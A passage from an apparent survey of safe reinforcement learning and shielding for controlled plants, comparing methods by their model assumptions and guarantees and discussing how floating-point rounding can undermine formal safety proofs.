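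SPICE did worse than CSC-MBPO on three problems. Its linear formulas may have been too inaccurate there, and it looks only a few steps ahead, so it can miss danger further ahead. REVEL avoids this limited lookahead by using an invariant, but it needs a hand-built model. Wu and colleagues use a learned model as the plant in an ordinary proof, but the proof covers only the learned model.

The newer methods from 2025 and 2026 also depend on assumptions about the plant, but these can be weaker than a complete hand-built model.

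| Method | What has to be true | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| REVEL (2020) | The hand-built model covers everything the plant can do | Worst case |
| List of possible models (2019) | One model on the list is correct at all times | Worst case |
| SPICE (2022) | The learned model rarely exceeds its error limit | Probabilistic, for a few steps |
| Feng and colleagues (2025) | The equations have the right form, and only some quantities are unknown | Probabilistic, with a chosen level of risk |
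| Hu and colleagues (2026) | The user's list contains every function in the plant's equations | Stability under every model that fits the data |
| *Robust Shielding* (2026) | The learned range of models includes the real plant | Safety under the learned model and its uncertainty |

Measurements can narrow down an unknown quantity, such as the strength of a brake, but they help less when the model's equations have the wrong form. A wrong formula can fit all the data collected so far and fail in a new situation, so an engineer still has to judge whether the form is right.

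### Proofs over real numbers and computers that round

Even with a correct model, rounding can undermine a safety proof over exact real numbers, such as Fulton and Platzer's. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.7 comes out slightly below 0.8, so a monitor that requires a sum below 0.8 would accept it, even though the exact sum equals 0.8. Engineers can treat rounding as a small disturbance and prove safety with a margin that covers it. This works only if they have a reliable bound on the total rounding error, including the error inside the network.
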